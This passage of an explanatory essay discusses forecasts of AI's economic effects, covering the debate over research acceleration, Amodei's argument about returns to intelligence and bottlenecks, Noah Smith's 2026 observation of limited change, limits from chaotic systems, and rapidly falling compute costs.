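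Both sides can accept that AI has doubled the pace of research. Erdil asks whether each gain would make the next one come sooner if the computers stayed the same. Nobody has seen that happen, because companies keep buying more computers. Patel's forecast therefore extends a short trend, while Erdil's relies on the lack of evidence that the trend will continue. The gap between 20 and 50 per cent reflects this lack of evidence more than a disagreement about intelligence.

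### Capability and effect

Even a correct forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to predict how much AI will change the world. Economists ask how much one more worker would add to a farm's harvest, which depends on the land and machinery available. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking the same about intelligence. He argued that when intelligence is plentiful, other things limit progress, such as the speed of experiments, missing data, laws and the physical world.

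Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three of them spent on thinking and seven on experiments and trials. If AI made the thinking instant, development would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. But better thinking could also improve the experiments. If AI picked candidates so well that one trial succeeded where three used to fail, it would save much more time. Amodei expected gains of this second kind and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. So the returns to intelligence are low while the rest of the process stays the same, but may be much higher once people redesign it.

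In July 2026, Smith asked on the blog Noahpinion why so little had changed when machines were, he wrote, now more intelligent than people. People still drove to work and collected their pay, productivity had grown decently but not amazingly, and there were slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier. Some writers blame bottlenecks such as regulation. Smith takes seriously another possibility, related to Chollet's view and to Narayanan and Kapoor's, that people may already be near the maximum at some kinds of thinking. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any other bright person when discussing where to have lunch, and perhaps nobody could do much better at that.

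Limited information would also restrict what greater intelligence could achieve. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measuring current conditions 1,000 times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Even a far more intelligent system could not recover information that the measurements left out.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If regulation and old habits are the problem, large changes will come as people remove the bottlenecks, but if returns to intelligence are low, more capable models will not help much even then. Uneven ability is another possible explanation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says that models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which limits their productivity, so calling them superintelligent may be premature. The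 evidence from 2026 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the most capable models had been available for only a few months when Smith wrote, and businesses usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan, who expects slow change, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

AI could be important even if greater intelligence brought low returns, because people can run more of it. Smith compares AI with a way to manufacture land in any city. A company can run more AI systems by building data centres, whereas the number of human workers depends on birth rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending on AI stops growing. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would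 cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. If that happens, AI could transform the economy by greatly reducing the cost of work it can already do, even if no system ever became much more intelligent than the best people.
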